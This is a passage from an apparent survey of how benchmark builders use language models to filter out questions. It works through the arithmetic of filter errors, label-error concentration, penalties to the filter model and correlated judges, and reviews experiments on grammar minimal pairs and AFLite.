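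Claude could revise a rejected question and submit it again, and 45 of the 100 accepted questions passed only after a rewrite. SWAG was built in a similar way, by replacing wrong endings until the classifiers failed. Revising questions until they pass makes them hard for two particular models, so Lee and colleagues report this set as a stress test, separately from their 300 human-written questions.

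The difficulty filter in *EvoBrowseComp* also uses the models' wrong answers. Six models with search try each question three times, and the team discards the question if all six models succeed. The team also discards it if more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, because the question may then have more than one valid answer. Such agreement could equally come from a label error or a mistake that the models share, so the filter may discard some good questions.

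*KARL* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training search agents, uses a blunter filter. An agent tries each question eight times, and the pipeline removes the question if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong. Removing the questions the agent always gets wrong eliminates many broken questions, but also the hardest valid ones. This is reasonable in training, because a model learns little from a question it never solves, but a benchmark would lose the questions on which future models could improve. In one round, 13,882 candidates yielded 1,218 questions after all the filters. The next round used a stronger agent, and the pipeline removed noticeably more questions because the agent solved them every time.

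### The rules side by side

The table covers the main filters, first those without search and then those with it.

| Source and question set | Models and attempts | Search or source text | A question goes if | Grading and abstention | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arya, RECON | GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt each | off | two of three are right | a rule for each answer format; model may abstain | 190 of 1,604 (12%) |
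| Tao and colleagues, DiscoBench | one agent, one attempt | off | it is right and, in most cases, a second agent with search is too | LLM judge, then people; model must answer | 24 of 314 (8%) |
| Wong and colleagues, WideSearch | a group of models | off | any model is completely right | reference table | no count |
| *OfficeQA Pro*, memory screen | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | off | models can answer it from memory | reference answer | 246 left |
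| *The Tasteful Agent* | four judges | off | all four are right | stored label | 1,080 of 1,809 (60%) |
| *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* | the model under test, several attempts | off | any attempt is right | word overlap or LLM judge | varies by model |
| *OfficeQA Pro*, difficulty filter | two agents | on | both are right | reference answer | 113 of 246 (46%) |
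| Zhao and colleagues, LoHoSearch | DeepSeek-V3.2 agent, several attempts | on | it is right in multiple attempts | reference answer | no count |
| Lee and colleagues, synthetic set | GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | on | either is right | reference answer; abstaining counts as failure | 66 of 268 (25%) |
| *EvoBrowseComp* | six models, three attempts each | on | all six models are right | reference answer | no count |
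| *KARL*, training data | one agent, eight attempts | on | all eight are right, or all eight wrong | reference answer | 91%, with all other filters |

Filtering with models from more families catches more remembered answers, but it also biases the benchmark against each of those models, since the questions they answered correctly are removed. More attempts per model catch answers that the model recalls only some of the time, but if one correct attempt is enough to remove a question, they also remove more questions that the model guessed by luck. Forcing the model to answer has similar effects. Builders whose answers are guessable should therefore require several correct attempts before removing a question, or have people check the correct answers, as in DiscoBench. Builders whose answers are long tables can safely remove a question after one correct attempt, because a lucky guess is so unlikely.

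### What the removal counts leave open

The share of questions a filter removes depends on the model it uses as well as on the questions. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) presents InfoSeek, a set of more than 50,000 synthetic training questions, and reports that Qwen2.5-72B fails about 92% of them without search. The team used this figure to measure difficulty and kept the questions that Qwen answered. Filtering those out would have removed around 4,000 questions, and filtering with a stronger model would probably have removed more.

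Some papers don't give details of how they filtered their questions. *BrowseComp-V3* (2026), whose 300 questions combine text and images, says only that leading multimodal models filtered out trivial examples. Without tools, the best of nine models still answers 36 of the final questions (12%). The paper doesn't name the filter models or give the rule they followed, so a reader can't tell whether the filter tested for questions answerable without tools and missed these 36, or didn't test for them at all.

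Even complete counts don't show whether a filter removed the right questions. *The Tasteful Agent* removed five times as large a share as RECON, perhaps because its candidates were worse, its answers easier to guess or its judges stronger. Finding out how many removals were mistakes would require reading the rejected questions alongside the models' answers and deciding whether each model recalled the answer, inferred it from the wording or guessed it by chance. The DiscoBench reviewers did something close to this, but their published totals cover only the questions they removed. Builders who kept the rejected questions and the models' attempts could release them with the benchmark so that other researchers could check them.

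## What filtering does to a task set: the arithmetic

Benchmark builders rarely know how many tasks a filter removed by mistake. But if they can estimate how often the filter errs on each kind of task, they can calculate roughly which kinds will remain and in what numbers. They can use similar arithmetic to work out how many rejected tasks someone has to read to check the estimate.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

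Suppose models can answer a share m of the candidate tasks from memory. A search-necessity filter removes a share s of these (its sensitivity) and keeps a share c of the tasks that do require search (its specificity). The survivors then include m(1 − s) tasks that are answerable from memory and (1 − m)c that are not, so the answerable share among them is

m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)c].

With 200 candidates, m = 30%, s = 60% and c = 90%, the filter removes 36 of the 60 tasks answerable from memory and 14 of the 140 that require search. This roughly halves the share of answerable tasks, from 30% to 16% (24 of the remaining 150), but it also removes one in ten of the good tasks, which make up 28% of the 50 discards. Reducing the answerable share to 5% at the same specificity would require a sensitivity of about 89%.

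The share of a filter's discards that are mistakes depends on the candidates as well as the filter. If only 10 of the 200 tasks were answerable from memory, the same filter would remove six of those and 19 good ones, so 76% of its discards would be mistakes. A team whose task-writing model improves should therefore expect its old filter to discard more good tasks for each bad one it removes.

A filter improves the set only if it removes a larger share of the answerable tasks than of the others, so s + c must exceed 1. Statisticians call s + c − 1 Youden's J, which is 0 for random deletion and 1 for a perfect filter.

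*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly argues that scores stay inflated if a detector misses any contaminated items, meaning test items that the model saw in training. One detector in its experiments missed about 14% of contaminated items and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. With those error rates, the formula implies that 6% of the items left after filtering would be contaminated if 30% of the original items were, and 27% if 70% were.

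The paper also warns that the remaining tasks may not represent the original benchmark. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats all tasks that require search alike, but the 14 good tasks lost above would probably not be a random sample.

### Tasks that survive by luck

A filter's sensitivity depends partly on how many times the filter model tries each task, because a model may recall a fact on one attempt and miss it on the next. If the model succeeds with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts fail and the task stays in the set is (1 − q)^k.

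Suppose the filter model can never answer half of 100 questions and answers each of the others 30% of the time. It scores 15% on the full set. If the filter gives the model one attempt at each question and removes those it answers correctly, about 85 questions remain, including 35 that the model sometimes answers. If the model tries these 85 again, it will score about 12%. If the filter allows four attempts, about 62 questions remain and the rerun score is about 6%. It takes ten attempts to bring that score below 1%.

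This is regression to the mean. The filter keeps tasks that the model failed through bad luck as well as tasks it cannot do, and the model is likely to get some of the unlucky ones right on a second run. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found the reverse case, selection on good luck, in a benchmark that compares agents with and without added "skills". Where agents had succeeded in at least 80% of trials without a skill, adding one seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. In trials not used for the selection, the drop was only 0.5 points. A builder who wants to report the filter model's closed-book accuracy on the finished set should therefore run the model again.

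Success rates on real tasks often fall between 0% and 100%. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Under one setting, each of four models had both passes and failures on between 11 and 19 of the tasks. The Gemini model failed six tasks on every attempt and passed none on all eight. If it were the filter model, removing every task it passed at least once would leave six tasks, and removing only those it passed every time would leave all 25.

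Extra attempts also become less useful. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the chance of failing every attempt fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula predicts, but the average over many problems improved much more slowly because some had tiny success rates. The same slowdown affects a filter. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average q among questions that survive k attempts is 1/(k + 2), so the rerun score is 33% after one attempt, 17% after four and 10% after eight.

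When answers can be guessed, more attempts also remove more good questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the answer options without the question, in eight random orders. A blind guesser would get at least one of the eight right on 90% of questions, so removing a question after any success would have removed most of the set. Ovcharov required five successes, which a blind guesser reaches on only 2.7% of questions. This higher threshold makes the filter less sensitive, so a question that the model gets right half the time still survives 64% of the time.

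Haiku's actual results were far from pure guessing. It answered 1,419 questions correctly in all eight attempts, compared with 0.2 expected from guessing, and answered 29.3% of all questions wrong every time, compared with 10%. This split makes filtering easier, because a few attempts are enough to catch the questions that a model almost always answers correctly.

### Wrong reference answers accumulate

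Sound questions leave a filtered set when the filter model answers them correctly, while questions with wrong reference answers usually stay. If no attempt ever matches a wrong reference answer, and the filter model answers a share p of the sound questions correctly, an initial error rate e becomes

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

Suppose 10 of 200 questions (5%) have wrong reference answers. A no-search filter model that correctly answers 10% of the 190 sound questions removes 19 of them, leaving 10 errors among 181 questions, or 5.5%. A model with search that correctly answers 80% of the sound questions removes 152, leaving 10 errors among 48, or 21%. The table shows the error rate after filtering for other starting points.

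| Errors before filtering | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 80% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 21% | 51% |
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

A search-necessity filter therefore barely concentrates errors as long as models know few of the answers, but a strong difficulty filter can leave a set where much of the apparent difficulty comes from faulty marking. In *OfficeQA Pro*, the difficulty filter cut 246 questions to 133. If 12 of the 246 had wrong reference answers and all 12 survived, the error rate would have risen from 5% to 9%. The same calculation applies to tasks that nobody could complete, such as a comparison that requires unpublished figures.

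*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. Two teams had independently relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply a filter and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. According to the newer relabeling, 11.1% of all the images had a wrong label. The share rose to 28% among images that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

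These figures are lower than the formula predicts. About a quarter of the images survived the ResNet-50 filter, which implies that the classifier got roughly 80% of the correctly labeled images right. At that accuracy, the formula gives an error rate of 38%. The formula assumes that ResNet-50 would match none of the wrong labels, but it matched more than a third of them. Guo allows for this with a more general identity, in which the error rate after filtering equals the original rate times the share of wrongly labeled items that survive, divided by the share of all items that survive.

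The simple formula is therefore an upper limit for a given p. Short-answer search questions may come closer to that limit than ImageNet does, since a model is unlikely to guess a particular wrong name or date by chance. The main exception would be an error that is also common on the web, because the model may have learned it.

Errors concentrate most when the filter models rarely fail on sound items. In CIFAR-10, a set of simpler images, fewer than 1% of labels were wrong, but after one of the strictest filters, seven of the 13 remaining images were mislabeled. Filtering also concentrates disputed answers. VQA v2 has ten human answers for each of its questions about images. In Guo's sample, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer on 19% of all questions, and on 66% of the questions that six models all failed. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in sentence-pair data,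 where agreement among the human labelers fell as the filter model became stronger.

Human checks can prevent this build-up of errors. ImageNet-A, a set of images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, had about 10% wrong labels in Guo's audit, no more than ImageNet itself. People selected clear images after the filter. The classifiers also chose among only 200 classes, which makes a filter remove more images but concentrate errors less. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard expert questions, *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that models scored 30 to 40 points higher on faulty items after the items were corrected.

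Builders who can check the reference answers only once should do so after the difficulty filter. In the example above, a reviewer would find the same 10 errors by reading 48 questions instead of 200.

### The disadvantage of being the filter model

Suppose models A and B can each answer 40 of 100 questions without searching, independently of each other, and can answer half of the rest by searching. Both score 70%. The builder uses A for a no-search filter and removes the 40 questions that A can answer without searching. A can answer half of the remaining 60 by searching, so it scores 50%. B can answer 24 of the 60 without searching and 18 more by searching, so it still scores 70%, and the filter has created a 20-point difference between two equally good systems.

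If the benchmark is meant to measure search, A's lower score is more accurate, because both models find half of the answers they don't know. The filter removed the points A earned from memory but not the points B did. Filtering with both models would leave 36 questions and give each a score of 50%, but a third model with the same abilities and independent knowledge would still score 70%. If the third model knew 60% of the answers, its lead over A and B would grow from 10 points before filtering to 30 points after.

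The difference shrinks when A and B can answer the same questions without search. If the correlation between the questions each can answer this way is r, B's score after A's filter is 70 − 20r percent, so B scores 60% at a correlation of 0.5. Models from the filter model's own family are likely to lose more than others. A difficulty filter, which removes every question that A solves with search, has a larger effect. A scores zero in the filtering run, while B still scores 70% if the two models' successes are independent.

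Ovcharov found both patterns in the judges' examination. After filtering, Haiku picked the right option without seeing the question 20.4% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. Most other models were close to chance, but GPT-5.6 was right 51.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Ovcharov found no evidence that memory of the published examination explained this, so these models were probably better at recognizing which option sounded like real law.

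Among 12 models, those that more often chose the same option as Haiku tended to show a larger gap between the rejected and the accepted questions. The correlation was 0.89, or 0.58 without one model that answered "A" to nearly everything. Even the lower figure supports the idea that a filter penalizes models resembling the filter model. Phang and colleagues, using 18 filter models, also found that nearly every model fell in rank when it was the filter model.

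These results suggest leaving the filter models out of the ranking, or at least marking their scores. Filtering with every model in the ranking would treat them more evenly, but it would shrink the task set and still leave newer models with an advantage.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many builders use two or more judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If each of two judges misses 20% of unsuitable tasks and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If the misses have correlation r, the joint rate is

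0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8,

which is 12% at a correlation of 0.5. The second judge then removes only two fifths of the first one's misses, instead of four fifths.

The effect on a whole set also depends on how often judges reject good tasks. Suppose 30% of candidates are unsuitable, each judge rejects 10% of the good ones, and the builder discards a task if either judge rejects it. With one judge, 8.7% of the remaining tasks are unsuitable. With two judges, the share falls to 2.1% if their errors are independent and to 5.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

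Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together.

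Kohli converts the average correlation r into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of judges on the panel. This panel's effective number is 2.2, and adding judges could not raise it above 2.6 if the average correlation stayed the same.

The errors of more accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller open models. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between a frontier judge and one of the smaller models was only 0.07, so a weaker judge of a different kind may find more of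 the remaining mistakes than a second strong one, though it would also reject more good tasks.

Some of this clustering may arise because some items are hard for every judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, but the paper cautions that varying difficulty could produce such a result. In Kohli's main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independent voting. The cause doesn't change how many bad tasks get past both judges, but it matters when choosing another judge, because a judge with different training won't help much if the tasks are hard for every judge.

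Shared mistakes also affect the grading of no-search baselines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models' answers as the key for marking others and found that these judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The judges marked a wrong answer correct when it matched their own. DeepResearchEval runs the same risk by having GPT-5-mini grade its own baselines.

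### How many discards to read

Even with these formulas, a builder needs to read some of the discarded tasks. If people judge a random sample of n discards and find that a share w should have been kept, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[w(1 − w)/n]. At w = 28%, the share in the first example, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 78 tasks and a margin of 5 points requires 310. A builder who can't estimate w in advance should plan for the worst case, w = 50%, which requires 97 tasks for the 10-point margin and 385 for the 5-point margin.

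A smaller pool of discards needs a smaller sample. Arya removed 190 questions from RECON. If w is again near 28%, reading 56 of them would be enough for a 10-point margin, and about 118 for a 5-point margin. With only 45 discards, as in DeepResearchEval, it makes more sense to read them all. If a sample of n discards contains no mistakes, the true share of mistakes may still be as high as about 3/n, so 30 discards with no mistakes rule out only shares above roughly 10%.

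Estimating the filter's error rates requires reading a sample of the surviving tasks as well as a sample of the discards. In the first example, the filter removed 25% of the tasks, 28% of the discards were good and 16% of the survivors were answerable from memory. The original answerable share was therefore 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 30%. The filter caught 18 of those 30 percentage points, so its sensitivity was 60%. It kept 63 of the 70 percentage points of good tasks, so its specificity was 90%.

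People who check tasks make mistakes too, so the sample should include some items with known answers. One annotator in Guo's audit found wrong labels on 41% of 143 images from part of a benchmark, but missed four of 14 known errors. Correcting for those misses raised the estimate to 57%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 90%. The interval is wide because 14 known errors are too few to estimate the annotator's miss rate precisely.

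### Correcting for a judge's errors

When there are thousands of discards, a builder may want an LLM judge to read them all and people to check only some. The judge's raw count will be wrong in a predictable way. Let t be the true share of discards that should have stayed. If the judge recognizes a share s of these mistakes and a share c of the justified removals, it will report a mistake in a share p = st + (1 − c)(1 − t) of the discards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

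t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With s = 90% and c = 70%, the judge labels 47% of discards as mistakes when the true share is 28%. Even if the filter had made no mistakes, the judge would label 30% as mistakes. A better judge's estimate needs much less correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of review comments that people had labeled as similar or not. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. A judge with those error rates would label 27% of discards as mistakes when the true share is 28%.

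People still have to label enough examples to estimate s and c, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For the first judge above, with 100 labeled examples of each kind, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 11 points, no matter how many discards the judge labels. If people instead judged 200 random discards directly, the margin would be about 6 points, so using this judge makes the audit less precise for the same human work.

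Lee and colleagues also calculate when a judge's corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item, its accuracy must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise only if the true share lies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. They recommend first labeling about ten examples of each kind, then putting the remaining effort into the kind that contributes more to the uncertainty.

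*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small errors in the estimates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that the correction also does not help when a judge reports no problems at all, since without human data the true rate could be almost anything.

The estimate turns negative if the judge flags fewer problems than its false alarms alone should produce. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this limitation for medical tests. Arya's filter removed 11.8% of questions, while blind guessing among four options would remove 16%, so using 16% as the filter's false-removal rate would give a negative share of guessable questions. The real false-removal rate must have been lower, since RECON also has other question formats.

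A more serious problem is that a judge's error rates may differ between the tasks a filter discarded and other tasks. Suppose a filter and a judge auditing it each wrongly reject 10% of good tasks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The judge will then reject 55% of the good tasks that the filter rejected. Someone who measured the judge on ordinary tasks would expect it to find 90% of the filter's mistakes, but it would find only 45%. Such rates can vary greatly. Guo's two judges detected 68% of the wrong labels on the ImageNet images used to test them, but only one of the 14 or so that the annotator found in ImageNet-A.

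The safest way to use a judge is therefore to have people label a random sample of the discards. The builder can then adjust the share of mistakes they find by adding a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the discards and its rate on the sample. If people find mistakes in 25% of the sample, and the judge's rate is 40% on the sample and 44% on all the discards, adding half the difference gives 27%. The fraction to add depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. If the correlation is weak, the estimate stays close to the human figure.

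## Experiments that compare filtered and unfiltered benchmarks

Benchmark builders can estimate how often a filter errs by reading a sample of the items it discarded. To find out whether those errors change the benchmark's results, they have to score the same systems before and after filtering, and compare the filter's choices with a standard that does not come from a model. Two studies come close to this, though neither involves search. Filtering raised scores in a study of grammar and lowered them in a study of text classification and multiple-choice questions.

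### Three models check grammar pairs

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studies minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. One sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other unacceptable, and a language model passes if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the writer's labels, so benchmark builders pay them to check each pair. An LLM judge looks like a cheap substitute.

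The study used two public datasets that include every individual human choice. For 348 English sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, about 20 crowd workers per pair picked the more natural sentence. For 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, 12 native speakers of Quebec French picked the better-written one. In 19 of the English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French ones (6.6%), at most half of the people chose the intended sentence. These pairs have labels that people reject, though Tang and Qu note that a rejected label may reflect a difference of dialect rather than a mistake.

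Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each checked every pair by forced choice and by rating. In forced choice, the model picked one of the two sentences, and the pair was flagged if it picked the wrong one. In rating, the model scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and the pair was flagged if the intended sentence did not score higher. A majority vote of the three forced-choice runs served as a seventh validator.

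To find out how many human validators it takes to match a model, Tang and Qu shuffled the order of each pair's human judges 1,000 times. Each time, the first one, three or five people formed a panel of validators, and the judgments of everyone from the sixth person onward were the standard for both the panels and the models.

The authors preregistered the study in two phases. They set the measures and decision rules for the comparison with people before any validator had produced output, and those for the effect on tested models before scoring any of those models. Otherwise, with seven validators, two datasets and several possible measures, they could have looked at the results first and then chosen whichever combination gave a striking one.

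On the English pairs, the three forced-choice validators agreed with the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, more often than a panel of five people (93.4%). But they caught only 9% to 20% of the rejected labels, while one person caught 47%.

The high agreement means very little, because agreement alone can't distinguish a careful validator from one that approves everything. People support about 94.5% of the English labels, so a validator that never flagged anything would agree with them about 94.5% of the time. The panel of three models flagged almost nothing, only 1.7% of the pairs.

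Rating caught more of the rejected English labels (38% to 52%), but only 9% to 19% of its flags were correct. The models did better on the French pairs, where forced choice caught 38% to 46% of rejected labels and rating caught 68% to 75%. One person caught 50%. F1 combines the share of rejected labels caught with the share of flags that were correct, and on this measure the best validator on each dataset beat one person but not three.

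The preregistered test required the best validator to score clearly below a panel of three people on the English pairs. It scored 0.077 lower, but with only 19 rejected labels, the 95% interval ran from 0.304 below the panel to 0.150 above it. The preregistered protocol defined this outcome as a weak pass.

### Which sound pairs the filter removed

In the second phase, Tang and Qu scored ten open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on all the pairs. Their main filter used Gemini's ratings, which had the best F1 on the English pairs. Among only the pairs that most people supported, they tested whether those the filter flagged were harder for the ten models than those it accepted.

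The flagged pairs were 18.9 points harder (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1), above the preregistered threshold of 2 points. The gap appeared for all ten models and all 70 combinations of a model and a validator. It stayed between 17.5 and 20.3 points when any one grammatical phenomenon was left out, so no single phenomenon explains it. Removing all flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, whereas removing the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged.

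Filtering on the validators' flags would remove a French pair that people find clear and most models get wrong. The intended sentence uses *copinages* for favours between friends that took up half of a programme, and the other sentence uses *plugs*. Eleven of the 12 native speakers chose *copinages*, but only two of the ten tested models preferred it. Six of the seven validators flagged the pair.

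The filter removed 426 of the French pairs, including 85 of the 112 with rejected labels. Its sensitivity was 76% and its specificity 78%, and the share of rejected labels fell from 6.6% to 2.1%. By the previous section's calculation, the filter still worked on these pairs. But that calculation treats all sound items alike, and the 341 sound pairs that the filter removed were much harder for models than the sound pairs it kept.

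Removing only the pairs whose labels people rejected also raised scores on the French set, because models tend to fail those pairs too. Gemini's filter raised them by another 3.4 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 87.9% on all the French pairs, 91.0% after the human filter and 94.4% after Gemini's, which cut its measured error rate by more than half, from 12.1% to 5.6%. On the English set, where Gemini flagged only 31 pairs, the two filtered versions gave the same average.

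The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs swapping order. Such a filter does little harm to comparisons between models, but it makes models look closer to native speakers than they are.

### Flags from people, and a Dutch replication

Pairs on which any validator disagrees with the label may simply be hard. After seeing their main results, Tang and Qu tested this by having either one person or the majority of three flag pairs, while the remaining people judged which pairs were sound. The table gives the results on the sound pairs. The main filter's gap differs slightly from 18.9 because fewer people judged which pairs were sound.

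| Source of the flags | Share of sound pairs flagged | How much harder flagged pairs were for the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 11.4% | 13.7 points |
| Majority of three people | 5.9% | 21.7 points |
| Gemini, rating (main filter) | 19.4% | 19.5 points |
| Claude, rating | 19.6% | 22.2 points |
| GPT, rating | 24.6% | 18.9 points |
| Gemini, forced choice | 4.6% | 30.4 points |
| Claude, forced choice | 6.2% | 29.7 points |
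| GPT, forced choice | 5.7% | 27.5 points |
| Majority of the three models, forced choice | 4.3% | 32.2 points |

A single human validator would therefore have produced a large part of the main filter's gap. The filter's gap is 5.8 points larger than one person's, with an interval from 1.3 to 10.1. The forced-choice results are stronger evidence of a bias specific to models. The forced-choice validators flagged about as many sound pairs as three people did, and the pairs they flagged were 5.8 to 10.5 points harder, although the interval for GPT included zero.

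Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models are trained on similar text, so a sentence that a validator rates as unnatural also gets a low probability from the tested model. They mention rare words as a likely source, but their data don't show why the errors coincide.

The wording of the request also matters. In a further test, the models saw the intended label and had to decide whether most native speakers would agree with it, which is closer to what a judge does in many benchmark pipelines. The pairs they flagged were still 14.2 to 18.9 points harder, but this gap was not clearly larger than the gap for pairs flagged by one person. A model that reviews a label may therefore be less biased in this respect than one that answers the item. The models' F1 for finding rejected labels was never clearly higher than one person's.

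A later experiment used a third dataset, BLiMP-NL, which has human ratings for 756 Dutch pairs. The prompts, filter, tested models and criteria were frozen before anything was run on it. Sound pairs that the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and removing all the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random.

The difference between model and human filtering was less clear in Dutch. All seven validators flagged harder pairs than a single human rater did, but only one of the differences had an interval that excluded zero, and the human-filtered and model-filtered sets gave the same average score. Results in three languages now support the claim that filtering by a model raises scores, but the evidence that it raises them more than a human check would comes mainly from the French pairs.

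### AFLite with 18 filter models

Phang and colleagues studied filters of the opposite kind, which delete the examples that a model finds easy. They adapted AFLite, the deletion method from 2020, so that it could filter a test set without training on it. The adapted method works as follows:

1. Train a pretrained model briefly on the task, using a tenth of the training examples or 5,000 of them, depending on the dataset. Use it to turn every training and test example into a list of numbers.
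2. Train a simple classifier on a random portion of the training examples in this form, and have it predict the label of every test example. Do this 64 times with different portions.
3. Delete each test example that at least 75% of the classifiers (48 of the 64) got right.
4. Delete the most predictable training examples too, up to a fixed number, and start again from the second step. Stop when a round finds fewer predictable training examples than that number.

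The team applied this method with 18 filter models to four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test sentence-pair inference, the task also used for the early partial-input baselines, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The team then fully trained all 18 models and scored each on every filtered set, averaging over three filter runs and three training runs. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the test set.

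Scores fell on every benchmark after filtering, and they fell further when the filter model was stronger. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Random guessing among the three labels gives 33%. The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance.

The order of the models also changed from one filter to another, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filters may favour some models unfairly, or that the scores may have become so similar that a few examples decide the order. The second reason probably explains much of the change, since nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45% on those two datasets after filtering. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher.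 The scores of the ten models in the grammar study also stayed apart, and the models kept the same order.

When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model being tested, the tested model dropped several places in the ranking. This happened to every model except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose, so random noise does not explain the drops. The tested copy and the filtering copy were trained separately on the task, so the penalty came from the base model they shared. A company that builds a research system on a filter's base model could face the same disadvantage, even after changing the model considerably.

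The filters also kept examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI example, and the datasets include only examples where at least three gave the same label, so agreement cannot be lower than 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full MNLI test set, 73.2% among the examples left by the strongest filter, and about 91% among those deleted in the first round. Some of the remaining examples may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabeled, and the team could not separate these groups. The team suggests combining several filter models to spread the penalty, but expects this would not reduce the share of contested examples.

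### Later comparisons

Current language models can do most tasks without special training, so few builders now train classifiers to filter a benchmark. Instead, they filter it by having a model answer the questions directly, which has similar effects. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a natural comparison in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's builders discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more in the style of the remaining ones without filtering them. Two GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones. The new questions may also be easier for other reasons, and nobody can rerun the original filter because the model is no longer available.

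*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) removed easier items from three established multiple-choice benchmarks, and some models changed rank.

*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, includes enough detail to calculate how much such a rule can affect scores. Four models tried 2,200 candidate questions, and the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly went to human review. The models' average accuracy on those 1,013 questions was 36%. At least three models answered each of the remaining questions correctly, so the average on all 2,200 must have been between 57% and 71%. The selection alone therefore lowered the average by at least 20 points.

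Ovcharov's filter for the judges' examination is a closer parallel to a search-necessity filter, because it made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer without seeing the question. It removed about a third of the questions, and Ovcharov then gave 13 models a sample of kept and removed questions in full. Haiku answered 57.5% of the kept questions and 80.5% of the removed ones correctly. Weighting these scores by the size of each group gives about 65% for the whole examination, so the filter lowered Haiku's score by about 7 points. GPT-5.6 scored 96% on both groups, so its lead over Haiku widened from 31 points to 38.

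Haiku does not appear to have lost more than comparable models did. The same calculation gives losses of between 5 and 9 points for ten of the other twelve models. The penalty for being the filter model was clear when the question was hidden but did not show up when the models could read it. The sample had only 200 removed questions, so a penalty of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a filter that tests a model without part of the input may be fairer to that model than one that gives it everything, because the model can use abilities the filter didn't test once the input is complete.

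### The same disagreement, read in opposite ways

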